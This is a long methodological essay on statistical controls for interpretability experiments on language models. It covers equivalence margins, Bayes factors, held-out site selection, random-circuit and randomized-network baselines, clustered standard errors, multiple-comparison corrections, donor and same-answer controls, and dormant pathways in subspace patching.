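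Choosing the margin is the hard part. In Huang's audit of GPT-2 small, the average effect was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads. A margin of 0.05 nats would tolerate a 5% relative loss in the answer's probability. With that margin, the random heads could pass but the layer-matched heads could not, however many prompts Huang used. With a margin of 0.10, both could pass, so a researcher who picks the margin after seeing these effects can decide whether the layer-matched heads pass.

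*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin to classify changes in behaviour. The models can answer a question themselves or give up points to consult an expert. If the 95% interval for a change in the consultation rate lies entirely above zero, the change counts as a reversal, because a larger deduction should discourage consultation. Otherwise, if the interval lies within 5 percentage points of zero, the change counts as "little change". By this rule, an increase of 0.7 percentage points with an interval of 0.3 to 1.1 would be a reversal, even though the interval is far inside the margin. Reporting both that the interval excludes zero and that it lies within the margin would be clearer than choosing one label.

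### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is another way to find evidence for a null. It measures how many times more probable the data are if the control has no effect than if it has one. To calculate it, the researcher must say in advance which effects she would expect if there is one. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. For an estimate x with standard error s, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is then

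BF = √((s² + τ²) / s²) × exp(−(x² / 2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + τ²)))

For the control effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, this gives:

| Expected spread of effects, τ | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 4.9 |
| 1.00 | 12 |

The data are the same in every row. A wide prior puts most of its probability on large effects, so a small observed effect is strong evidence against it. Someone who wants to show that a control is inert can therefore make the evidence look stronger by choosing an implausibly wide prior.

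For a control site, a natural choice is a prior with a spread similar to the target's effect (0.40 here), because under the rival explanation the control would have a comparable effect. The researcher should also report the results for narrower and wider priors. If the conclusion changes within a plausible range, the data don't settle the question. Choosing an equivalence margin takes just as much judgement, but I find the margin easier to check because readers can compare it with the interval and substitute their own.

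### Choose the sites on one dataset and test them on another

None of these tests is valid if the researcher picked the target because it had a large effect in the same data. The patching experiment by You and colleagues is a good example of how to separate choosing the target from testing it.

They patched the residual stream of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and SmolLM3-3B between two versions of the same question with different terms, for example one where consulting the expert is free and one where it costs points. The outcome is the decision margin, which is the log-probability of choosing the expert minus that of the most probable answer. They chose the sites as follows:

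1. On 128 questions from one dataset, they scanned eight layers at three positions: the number stating the cost, the end of the terms, and the final token, where the model responds.
2. They fixed one layer for the cost number and one for the response position. For the response position, they excluded the last tenth of the network, where a patch would change the output almost automatically.
3. They tested only these two sites in each model, on 512 questions from a different dataset, with the original terms and with new wording and numbers.

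At each site they also added a random vector of the same length as the patch's displacement, and subtracted its effect:

adjusted effect = (patched − unmodified) − (random − unmodified)

This directly compares two directions at one site, so it can show that the content of the patch matters but not that its location does. Testing site specificity would also require calculating the adjusted effect at a control position and comparing the two effects question by question.

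Subtracting a control can also create an effect. If the patch does nothing and the random vector lowers the margin by 0.3, the adjusted effect is +0.3. You and colleagues guard against this well by patching in both directions. If introducing a cost makes the model consult more, copying the "cost" state into the free version should raise the margin, and copying the "free" state into the costly version should lower it. An artefact of +0.3 in both directions would fail this test.

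The study used a sign-flip test. If a patch has no effect, the adjusted effect for each question should be as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs at random 2,000 times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Of 36 comparisons, 18 were significant in both directions after correction for multiple testing.

The successful results generalize to a new dataset, but the 18 failures are hard to interpret. A failure could mean that the site was a false positive in the scan, that the effect doesn't carry over to the new questions or that the test was too weak. The effect of describing the cost as a wait passed at the response position in all three models but not at the cost number. Concluding that the effect is larger at the response position would repeat the mistake from the start of this section, because that claim requires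 a direct comparison of the two sites.

### Testing a circuit against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for whole circuits. They define a circuit as a set of edges, which are connections between components, and knock it out by replacing what passes along them. Two of their tests compare a candidate circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test keeps only the circuit and checks how closely its performance matches the full model's. The partial necessity test knocks the circuit out and measures how much the performance changes.

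The second test is close to an ablation with random control sites:

1. Choose a reference distribution, which is a rule for drawing random circuits. Shi and colleagues build theirs from random paths that run from the model's input to its output.
2. Choose a percentile q. They use 90%.
3. Assume, as the null hypothesis, that knocking out the candidate does more damage than knocking out a random circuit with a probability of at most q.
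4. Draw n random circuits (they draw 100) and count how often the candidate does more damage.
5. Calculate how likely a count at least this high would be if the true probability were exactly q. Under that assumption, the count follows a binomial distribution.

To support a claim that the candidate site's effect is above the 90th percentile of control sites, it must be larger than the effects of at least 96 of 100 randomly drawn controls (p = 0.024), because 95 would give p = 0.058. If the candidate's effect is larger in every draw, 29 draws are enough, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A claim about the 99th percentile would take 299 draws, again with the candidate's effect larger in every one.

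The binomial test differs from the rank test, which checks whether the candidate circuit could be just another random draw. If the candidate wins all 100 comparisons, the rank test gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01, and the binomial test gives p = 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The smaller p-value is strong evidence that the circuit beats at least 90% of random ones, but it isn't stronger evidence that the circuit is unique.

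Shi and colleagues also propose three stricter tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on an input. The independence test checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its normal performance. The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges. To do this, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of that path's edges and use the resulting change to estimate the effect of removing an irrelevant edge.

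They tested six circuits. Two are synthetic, which means that researchers compiled a known program into a transformer and therefore know the true circuit. The others continue a repeated sequence (induction), pick the right name in sentences about Mary and John, complete a date range with a later year (greater-than), and predict variable names in Python documentation (docstring):

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | More damage than random circuits from the rest of the model? | More damage than random circuits from the whole model? |
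|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Yes | No |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main text lists it as passing, but the appendix lists it as failing and reports that fewer than half of its edges can be distinguished from irrelevant ones.

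Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Both tests take the desired property as the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes if no significant violation is found, which is more likely with a small dataset. The induction circuit passed the independence test with p = 0.669, but its dataset has only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss real violations. An equivalence test of the kind described above would instead require the data to rule out a meaningful violation. Shi and colleagues' permutation formula also omits the added 1, which allowed the greater-than circuit to get a p-value of 0.000.

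### The reference distribution sets the difficulty

Knocking out the docstring circuit did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits from the rest of the model, but not significantly more than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the whole model. The second test is harder to pass because those random circuits can include some of the docstring circuit's own edges. If most of the docstring circuit's edges are essential, removing a few may do as much harm as removing all of them. The first result therefore suggests that the circuit's edges matter more than other edges, while the second suggests that knocking out the whole circuit isn't unusually damaging for a set of that size.

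The size of the random circuits also matters. In the sufficiency test, the names and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of its edges, but this comparison favors large candidate circuits. If each edge has a 90% chance of being in the random circuit, the chance that it contains all k of the candidate's edges is 0.9ᵏ, which is 12% for 20 edges and 0.003% for 100. Nearly every random circuit will therefore lack some of a large candidate's edges, and it will perform worse if those edges are important. The induction and docstring circuits are smaller, and they outperformed random circuits with 30% of the model's edges.

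Shi and colleagues also found that knocking out the entire model had less impact than knocking out only the names circuit or the greater-than circuit. They saw this when they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. This is possibly because replacing everything gives the model's normal response to the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two runs in a way that would never occur naturally. They conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

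A study with control sites should describe its reference distribution as precisely as its target: the pool from which random sets are drawn, the size of each set, whether sets can overlap with the target, and what replaces the removed activations. Without these details, readers can't interpret a result such as "better than 90% of random sets".

### Would new data select the same target?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that the tests by Shi and colleagues take the circuit as given, although the same discovery method might have found a different circuit with different prompts. A direct comparison between a fixed target and a fixed control has the same limitation.

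In a study of how much circuits vary, the effect of patching an individual edge in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When the effects were estimated from gradients, a popular approximation that avoids running every patch, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The average effect can still be estimated precisely despite this variation across prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. Choosing which edges to keep can be less reliable, because many edges may have scores close to the cut-off, and small changes in the data can move them across it.

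The researchers resampled the prompts 100 times, searched for a circuit each time and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

Resampling the original dataset gave an average of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share 2 × 0.561 / (1 + 0.561) ≈ 72% of their edges. New datasets of the same kind gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. It's odd that new datasets produced more stable circuits than resamples did, since fresh prompts should vary at least as much if the datasets are equally large. The exact figures may therefore depend on details such as dataset size.

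Changing the method could have a much larger effect. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two choices of settings gave circuits with 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). But some of the circuits in this comparison are poor. Those for the names task had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs, so their instability is weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable.

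Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For control sites, we can extend this idea to the whole comparison:

1. Resample the prompts used for selection.
2. Select the target again and draw new matched controls.
3. Calculate the direct contrast on separate test prompts.
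4. Repeat, and report how often each site becomes the target and how much the contrast varies.

If repeating the selection picks different sites but the contrast stays large, the selection method reliably finds important sites, though the evidence for any particular site is weaker. Repeating the selection would probably change little in Huang's study, where two halves of the prompts ranked the heads almost identically.

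### What counts as one observation?

All the standard errors so far assume that the observations are independent. Measurements from the same prompt usually aren't, and counting them separately makes a result look much more precise than it is.

The help-seeking study shows how much this can matter. At the highest cost, You and colleagues asked one model 2,291 questions under nine combinations of terms, or 20,619 decisions in total. It consulted the expert in 20.8% of them. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±0.55 percentage points. The reported interval is 19.3% to 22.3%, or ±1.5 points, which is 2.7 times as wide. The usual formula for this inflation is

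ratio of standard errors = √(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of measurements per question and r is the correlation between them. A ratio of 2.7 with m = 9 implies that r is about 0.8. The model mostly made the same choice for a question whatever the terms, so nine decisions provided little more information than one.

You et al. got the wider interval by cluster resampling. They drew questions at random with replacement, kept all of a question's decisions together, recalculated the result and repeated this 2,000 times. In a control-site experiment, each resampled prompt's effects at the target and at every control should likewise be kept together. If the researcher generated 500 prompts from ten templates, she should resample templates, because prompts from the same template may produce similar effects. With only ten templates, the interval will still tend to be too narrow, and fixing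 this requires adding templates rather than more prompts per template.

The right unit also depends on how far the claim is supposed to reach:

| What the researcher resamples or compares | What the result can generalize to |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The same sites in the same model, on similar prompts |
| Control sites | Other sites from the same pool |
| Training seeds | Other networks trained in the same way |
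| Models | Other models like those in the sample |

A very small p-value calculated over one kind of unit can't make up for having too few of another. Kadir and Sonntag, for example, compared against only one random set of heads. You and colleagues fine-tuned models with three seeds but averaged over the seeds before resampling questions, so their intervals show how much the results would vary with new questions, but not with new training runs. Henry's test sensibly used the win rates of 29 models rather than 493 separate cases, because the concepts within a model are correlated.

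### How many tests did the researchers run?

You et al. ran 72 tests, one for each combination of three models, two sites, three changes in the terms, two settings and two directions. If no patch had an effect, we would expect 3.6 of the tests to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁷², or 97.5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. You et al. used the Holm correction, which also limits the chance of any false positive to 5% but misses fewer real effects. With 72 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/72, the next with 0.05/71 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For three tests with p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0167 for every test, so only the first passes.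 The Holm thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass.

The correction for multiple comparisons also determines how many random draws a test needs. With 2,000 sign flips, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001 (about 0.0005), just below the corrected threshold of 0.05/72 (about 0.0007). With 1,000 flips, the smallest possible p-value would have been about 0.001, so no result could have been significant.

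A correction for multiple tests should count every test that could have led to a claim, even if the paper reports only the successful ones, but it doesn't need to count a scan on separate data. When You and colleagues chose their targets, they looked at 24 sites per model, but they only had to correct for the tests on new questions.

A claim that *every* control has a negligible effect needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because each control must pass its own equivalence test. But requiring every control to pass reduces power. If ten inert controls each have an independent 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only 11% of the time.

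### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many locations without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They suggest running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network and counting how many score at least as well as the trained one. The formula for the p-value is the same as in the rank test, with random networks in place of control sites.

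They tried this with probes, which are simple classifiers. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, were much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 20 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomized copies.

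Even the results for the middle layers are weaker than they look. With 20 random networks, p can't be lower than 0.048, so no layer could have passed a threshold corrected for BERT's 12 layers. That would take at least 239 networks, the same as the minimum number of control draws for 12 sets of heads. The paper's own test therefore repeats the salmon study's mistake. The failure to find a difference for film reviews is also not evidence that training added nothing, especially since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

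These experiments used probes rather than interventions, but the idea would be useful for control sites too. In *Represented but Ignored*, for example, the contrast between the late site and layer 1 may be due to depth alone. Repeating both patches in randomized copies of the model and measuring normalized recovery would test this. If the contrast is just as large in the random copies, it comes from the architecture and not from anything the model learned.

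## What do control sites leave untested?

Suppose the landmark patch from the Paris example passes every test so far. It recovers 0.80 of the clean result, hundreds of matched control patches recover almost nothing, and the difference holds on new prompts. The researcher can conclude that the landmark's position matters more than comparable positions, but she doesn't yet know what the patch changed there. It might have supplied the landmark's location, the landmark's name or the word "Paris" itself, or it might only have removed "Rome". Each of these explanations predicts a large effect at the landmark and a small one elsewhere, so no control site can distinguish between them.

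A control site also can't show which task the target serves. Juli Huang's target heads in GPT-2 small had a larger effect than both kinds of control heads, but their effect was not clearly larger on copying than on addition. To answer such questions, researchers have to keep the site fixed and change something else, such as the donor, the direction of the change or the task.

### Donors from another item

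In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, which is harder when the word names a different colour. In the preprint *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) creates a similar conflict for language models by redefining a familiar word. A prompt might state that "small" means "big" in a certain game and then ask for a synonym of "small". The model should answer "big", but the word's ordinary meaning favours "tiny". A neutral version of the prompt replaces "small" with a word such as "thing", so that nothing competes with "big".

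Wang patched activations from the neutral run into the conflict run at three positions: the defined word, its new meaning and the later repetition of the defined word. The outcome was the logit of "big" minus the logit of "tiny". The experiment covered five models with one to two billion parameters, using 32 items for four of the models and 14 for the fifth. Average normalized recovery was between 0.92 and 1.06 when all three positions were patched.

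The first donor control took all three activations from a different item, such as one where "hot" means "cold". Over 50 random pairings of items per model, average recovery ranged from −0.58 to −4.16, and even the best pairing had negative recovery. So activations from an arbitrary neutral prompt are not enough for recovery.

The second control changed the donor only at the new meaning ("big") and kept the other two patches matched to the item. Wang used ten donors per item. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model:

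| Model | New meaning not patched | Patched from the same item | Patched from another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.89 | 0.99 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 1.04 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.87 | 1.06 | −1.14 |

Most of the large gap between the last two columns is damage from the wrong donor. Patching in the right activation added only about 0.1 to 0.4 compared with leaving the position alone. The donor from another item usually brings in a different word, so patching it in is like giving the model a prompt in which "small" means "cold". The logit of "big" then falls by 7.6 to 16.9.

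This control therefore shows that the patch carries something specific to the item, but not whether that is the word "big" or the link between "big" and the word it defines. Wang acknowledges this and suggests using donors with the same target word. One example would be a prompt that defines "short" as "big".

*LOCUS* (Zijun Huang, 2026), also a single-author preprint, combines a donor control with a site control. The model, Janus-Pro-7B, generates an image as a sequence of 576 tokens. Huang ran it on pairs of prompts such as "a red car" and "a blue car", copied the hidden states from one run (the donor) into the other and checked whether the car changed colour. The colour changed in all six pairs when Huang copied the states at every image token. It changed in none when the donor differed in size instead of colour, or when a colour donor supplied the states for only the first 11 tokens.

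Zero out of six sounds decisive, but by the formula for null controls it is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. A larger sample from the same study gave a less tidy result:

| Attribute | Matching donor, all tokens | Donor for another attribute, all tokens | Matching donor, first tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 23 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Size | 17 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
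| Material | 21 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

The content of the donor clearly matters for colour and material, but for size, a donor about something else worked in nearly half the pairs. Huang attributes this to the automatic judge of "small" and "large", which is also affected by other changes in appearance. That may be right, but it would make the 17 successes with matching donors less convincing too. The site control alone (the last column) would have shown a clear contrast for all three attributes and would not have revealed this problem.

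### Same answer, different computation

Even a patch that depends on the donor's content may carry the result of a computation rather than the computation itself. Suppose a researcher thinks that an attention head tells the model to add. She patches it from "What is 6 + 3?" into "What is 6 − 3?", and the model answers 9. The head might have supplied the instruction to add, but it might equally have supplied the 9. Two further donors would distinguish these explanations:

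| Donor | Answer if the head carries the operation | Answer if the head carries the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 × 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 + 1 | 9 | 5 |

The donor "3 × 3" is a same-answer control because it has the same answer as the first donor but a different computation. The donor "4 + 1" uses the same operation as the first donor but has a different answer.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, another single-author preprint, used same-answer controls on attention heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The questions were about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For a head to count as carrying a computation, it had to meet four criteria:

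1. Ablating it harms one kind of question more than the others.
2. A simple classifier can read task information from its activation.
3. After an ablation, restoring its normal activation over the prompt repairs most of the damage.
4. Patching it into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the donor's computation, and matched controls don't have a similar effect.

Six single heads and two sets of five heads met the first three criteria, but none met the fourth. In five of these eight cases, the patch did almost nothing or moved the answer the wrong way, so no control was needed to reject the claim. In the other three, the patch moved the scores, and only the controls showed that the movement wasn't specific to the computation.

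One of these three, a head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, looked like an excellent candidate. Restoring its activation repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, and patching it from a question about adding hours into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. But the increase was 1.338 when the donor and recipient required the same operation. A same-computation control, not a same-answer one, thus revealed that the head apparently transfers a good deal of general information about the donor prompt.

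Same-answer controls mattered more for another Qwen head, where a small subspace seemed to encode choices such as "largest" or "smallest". A patch based on this subspace raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222, but donors that reached the same answer through a different computation could have a similar effect. The patch did not change the model's answer on any of ten questions where its decision was close.

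The heads may still carry some computation despite these failures. Quirke's positive controls worked only under some conditions. Adding a known task vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The main tests all required overriding an explicit request, so they may have been too hard to pass. The main tests also covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and the results for heads have no confidence intervals.

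### Random directions are weak opponents

The usual control for a direction is to add a random vector of the same length at the target. This rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size has the effect. In a wide model, though, the chosen vector can easily have a larger effect than a random one.

Suppose the output responds to movement along one direction *w*. In a wide model, a random direction barely overlaps with *w*, as with the random ablations in *Geometric Evolution Maps*. Its typical cosine with *w* is 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, or about 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. If the researcher's vector has a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with *w*, it moves the activation by 2 along *w*. A random vector of the same length typically moves it by 0.16. The researcher's vector therefore has about 13 times the effect, even though it mostly points elsewhere. Drawing a thousand random vectors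 instead of ten would give a smaller p-value, but it wouldn't make the test stricter, because the random vectors would still typically barely overlap with *w*.

Some researchers choose a control vector at right angles to the target direction, so that it contains none of that direction. This changes very little in a wide model, because a random direction with a cosine of 0.016 is already 89 degrees from the target. It matters more in a small subspace, such as one with ten dimensions, where the typical cosine is 0.32 and a random control would contain a fair amount of the target direction.

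Random directions do even worse when the patch replaces only the activation's component along the direction, because the patch then has an effect only if the donor and recipient differ along that direction and the direction influences the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. The average effect across *d* perpendicular directions is therefore 1/*d* of the whole, or about 0.02% with 4,096 dimensions.

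Random subspaces are weak controls in ablations because they can differ from the target subspace in how much of the activation they contain. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) notes this mismatch for the 20 random subspaces in one of its ablations, and makes a separate comparison that matches random subspaces to the target on variability.

A stronger opponent is a direction that the model produces itself on other inputs. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, compared both kinds. They rewrote multiple-choice questions without changing the task and looked for cases where Qwen3-32B got the original right and the rewrite wrong. They then moved the output of one attention layer in the direction from the failing version towards the original version. This repaired 16 of 37 failures. For each failure they also tried four random directions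 and four taken from other questions with the same correct answer letter, all matched in strength:

| Direction | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| From the same question | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| From other questions with the same answer letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Random | 0 of 148 (0%) |

The question's own direction still repairs clearly more failures than the control directions do. But directions from other questions sometimes repaired failures too, and a test that used only random directions would have missed this. The 37 failures come from only 23 original questions, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 37 independent failures.

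Random directions are a weak baseline, so failing to beat them is quite informative. In *LOCUS*, a classifier identified an image's colour from the token states 67% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But adding a colour direction to the first tokens overrode the colour in the prompt in only 26.7% of trials, about as often as a random direction did. Adding the same direction to all the tokens worked almost every time.

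### Dormant pathways

The tests so far assume that a successful patch works through the model's normal route. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that this assumption can be false when researchers patch only part of an activation. They focus on methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or subspace so that patching it changes the output as intended.

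A patch along a direction changes the output only if the donor and recipient differ along that direction and movement along it affects the output. These two properties can come from different parts of the direction. One part may differ between the prompts but be disconnected from the output. The other may be dormant, which means it could affect the output but hardly varies in normal runs. Patching along the sum of the two parts then shifts the dormant part by an amount that depends on the difference in the disconnected part.

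A network with three hidden units shows how this works. For an input x, the units are x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

The output is therefore always x, and the information travels through unit 3. Unit 1 varies but is disconnected, and unit 2 is dormant. Now take a donor with input 5 and a recipient with input 1, and patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The donor's component along the direction is 5/√2 and the recipient's is 1/√2, so the difference is 4/√2.
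2. Adding 4/√2 times the direction raises units 1 and 2 by 2 each.
3. The recipient's units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the donor's output.

| What the researcher patches | Units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
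| All three units | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

The patch along the direction succeeds perfectly even though unit 3, which normally determines the output, still holds the recipient's value. Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing the recipient's component along this direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which changes the output from 1 to 0, again through unit 2.

A null effect at a control site doesn't rule out a dormant pathway at the target. The control site may have no dormant pathway, or the researcher may not have searched for one. If she trains a direction at the target but tests a random direction at the control, she can't tell whether a difference comes from the site or from the training. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions can change the output even at sites where patching the whole activation has no significant effect. She should therefore train a direction at each control site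 too, with the same objective and the same amount of data.

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained one direction in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, and another in the residual stream, to represent which name comes first. They measured how much of the logit difference between the names each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the wrong name comes out ahead on average. They then split each direction into a part that later computation can read and a part that it should ignore:

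| What they patched | Removed, MLP | Answers flipped, MLP | Removed, residual stream | Answers flipped, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Removing the part of the trained direction that should be irrelevant eliminated most of its effect in the MLP, as would happen with a dormant pathway, but very little of its effect in the residual stream. The paper concludes that patching subspaces is safer in the residual stream and that dormant pathways are probably common in MLPs. The latter is plausible because GPT-2 small's MLP layers have 3,072 neurons but write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in an MLP's hidden layer don't affect its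 output.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such patches exist but reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. One of their objections is that the test of the readable part also rejects correct directions. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is obviously a correct direction. The output reads only the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of unit 3 that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

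The calculation is right, but it depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Rescaling that part to length 1, as the original code does, restores the output to 5 in this network, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the result worse. The rescaled test then also passes the dormant direction, because both directions have the same readable part. So the test can't distinguish a sound direction from a dormant one here, with or without rescaling. This is less of a problem in GPT-2 small, where the output of an MLP layer has 768 dimensions instead of one and different directions can have different readable parts.

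Their other main objection concerns the evidence from GPT-2 small. The MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They see this as a failure to find relevant structure rather than a convincing false discovery. This is a fair point about the strength of the example, but it doesn't explain why the direction removes 46.7% of the logit difference when the whole activation removes none of it.

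Tanyel and Ayvaz offer an explanation for how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. If the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, this can happen only when the rest has an opposing effect. In the MLP, the rest would have to contribute about −55 percentage points. Training with an objective that rewards a larger effect will find such a part if one exists. When they changed only the DAS objective, to reward matching the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

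This is a good reason to report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the effect of patching any trained direction. But this comparison doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, patching the dormant direction and patching the whole activation both give an output of 5, so the comparison shows no excess.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes the remaining disagreement as being about how often dormant pathways explain published results. Researchers also still disagree about what counts as the model's own route. Calling unit 2 dormant assumes that single units are the natural parts of the network, but Wu and colleagues point out that linear algebra has no preferred set of axes and that the same computation can have several valid descriptions. Their objection seems stronger for the residual stream than for MLP neurons, because each neuron applies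 its own nonlinear function, which gives us more reason to treat it as a real part.

### Which control tests which claim?

For the patch from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in", the controls would be:

| Claim | Control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Site: the patch works because it acts at the landmark | The same patch at many matched sites | Many of them recover about as much |
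| Content: the patch carries the landmark's location | Donors about Big Ben and about the Louvre | Big Ben favours "Paris" just as much, or the Louvre doesn't |
| Computation: the patch makes the model look up where the landmark is | A donor with the same answer by another route, such as "The capital of France is" | This donor recovers about as much |
| Direction: the way the activation moves matters | Equally long differences between unrelated prompts, as well as random vectors | They recover about as much |
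| Route: a trained direction uses the model's normal pathway | The whole activation, and a check that the units passing on the change vary in normal runs | The direction exceeds the whole, or the units barely vary |
| Task: the site serves questions about location in particular | The same patch, measured on another task that the model does well | The other task suffers about as much |
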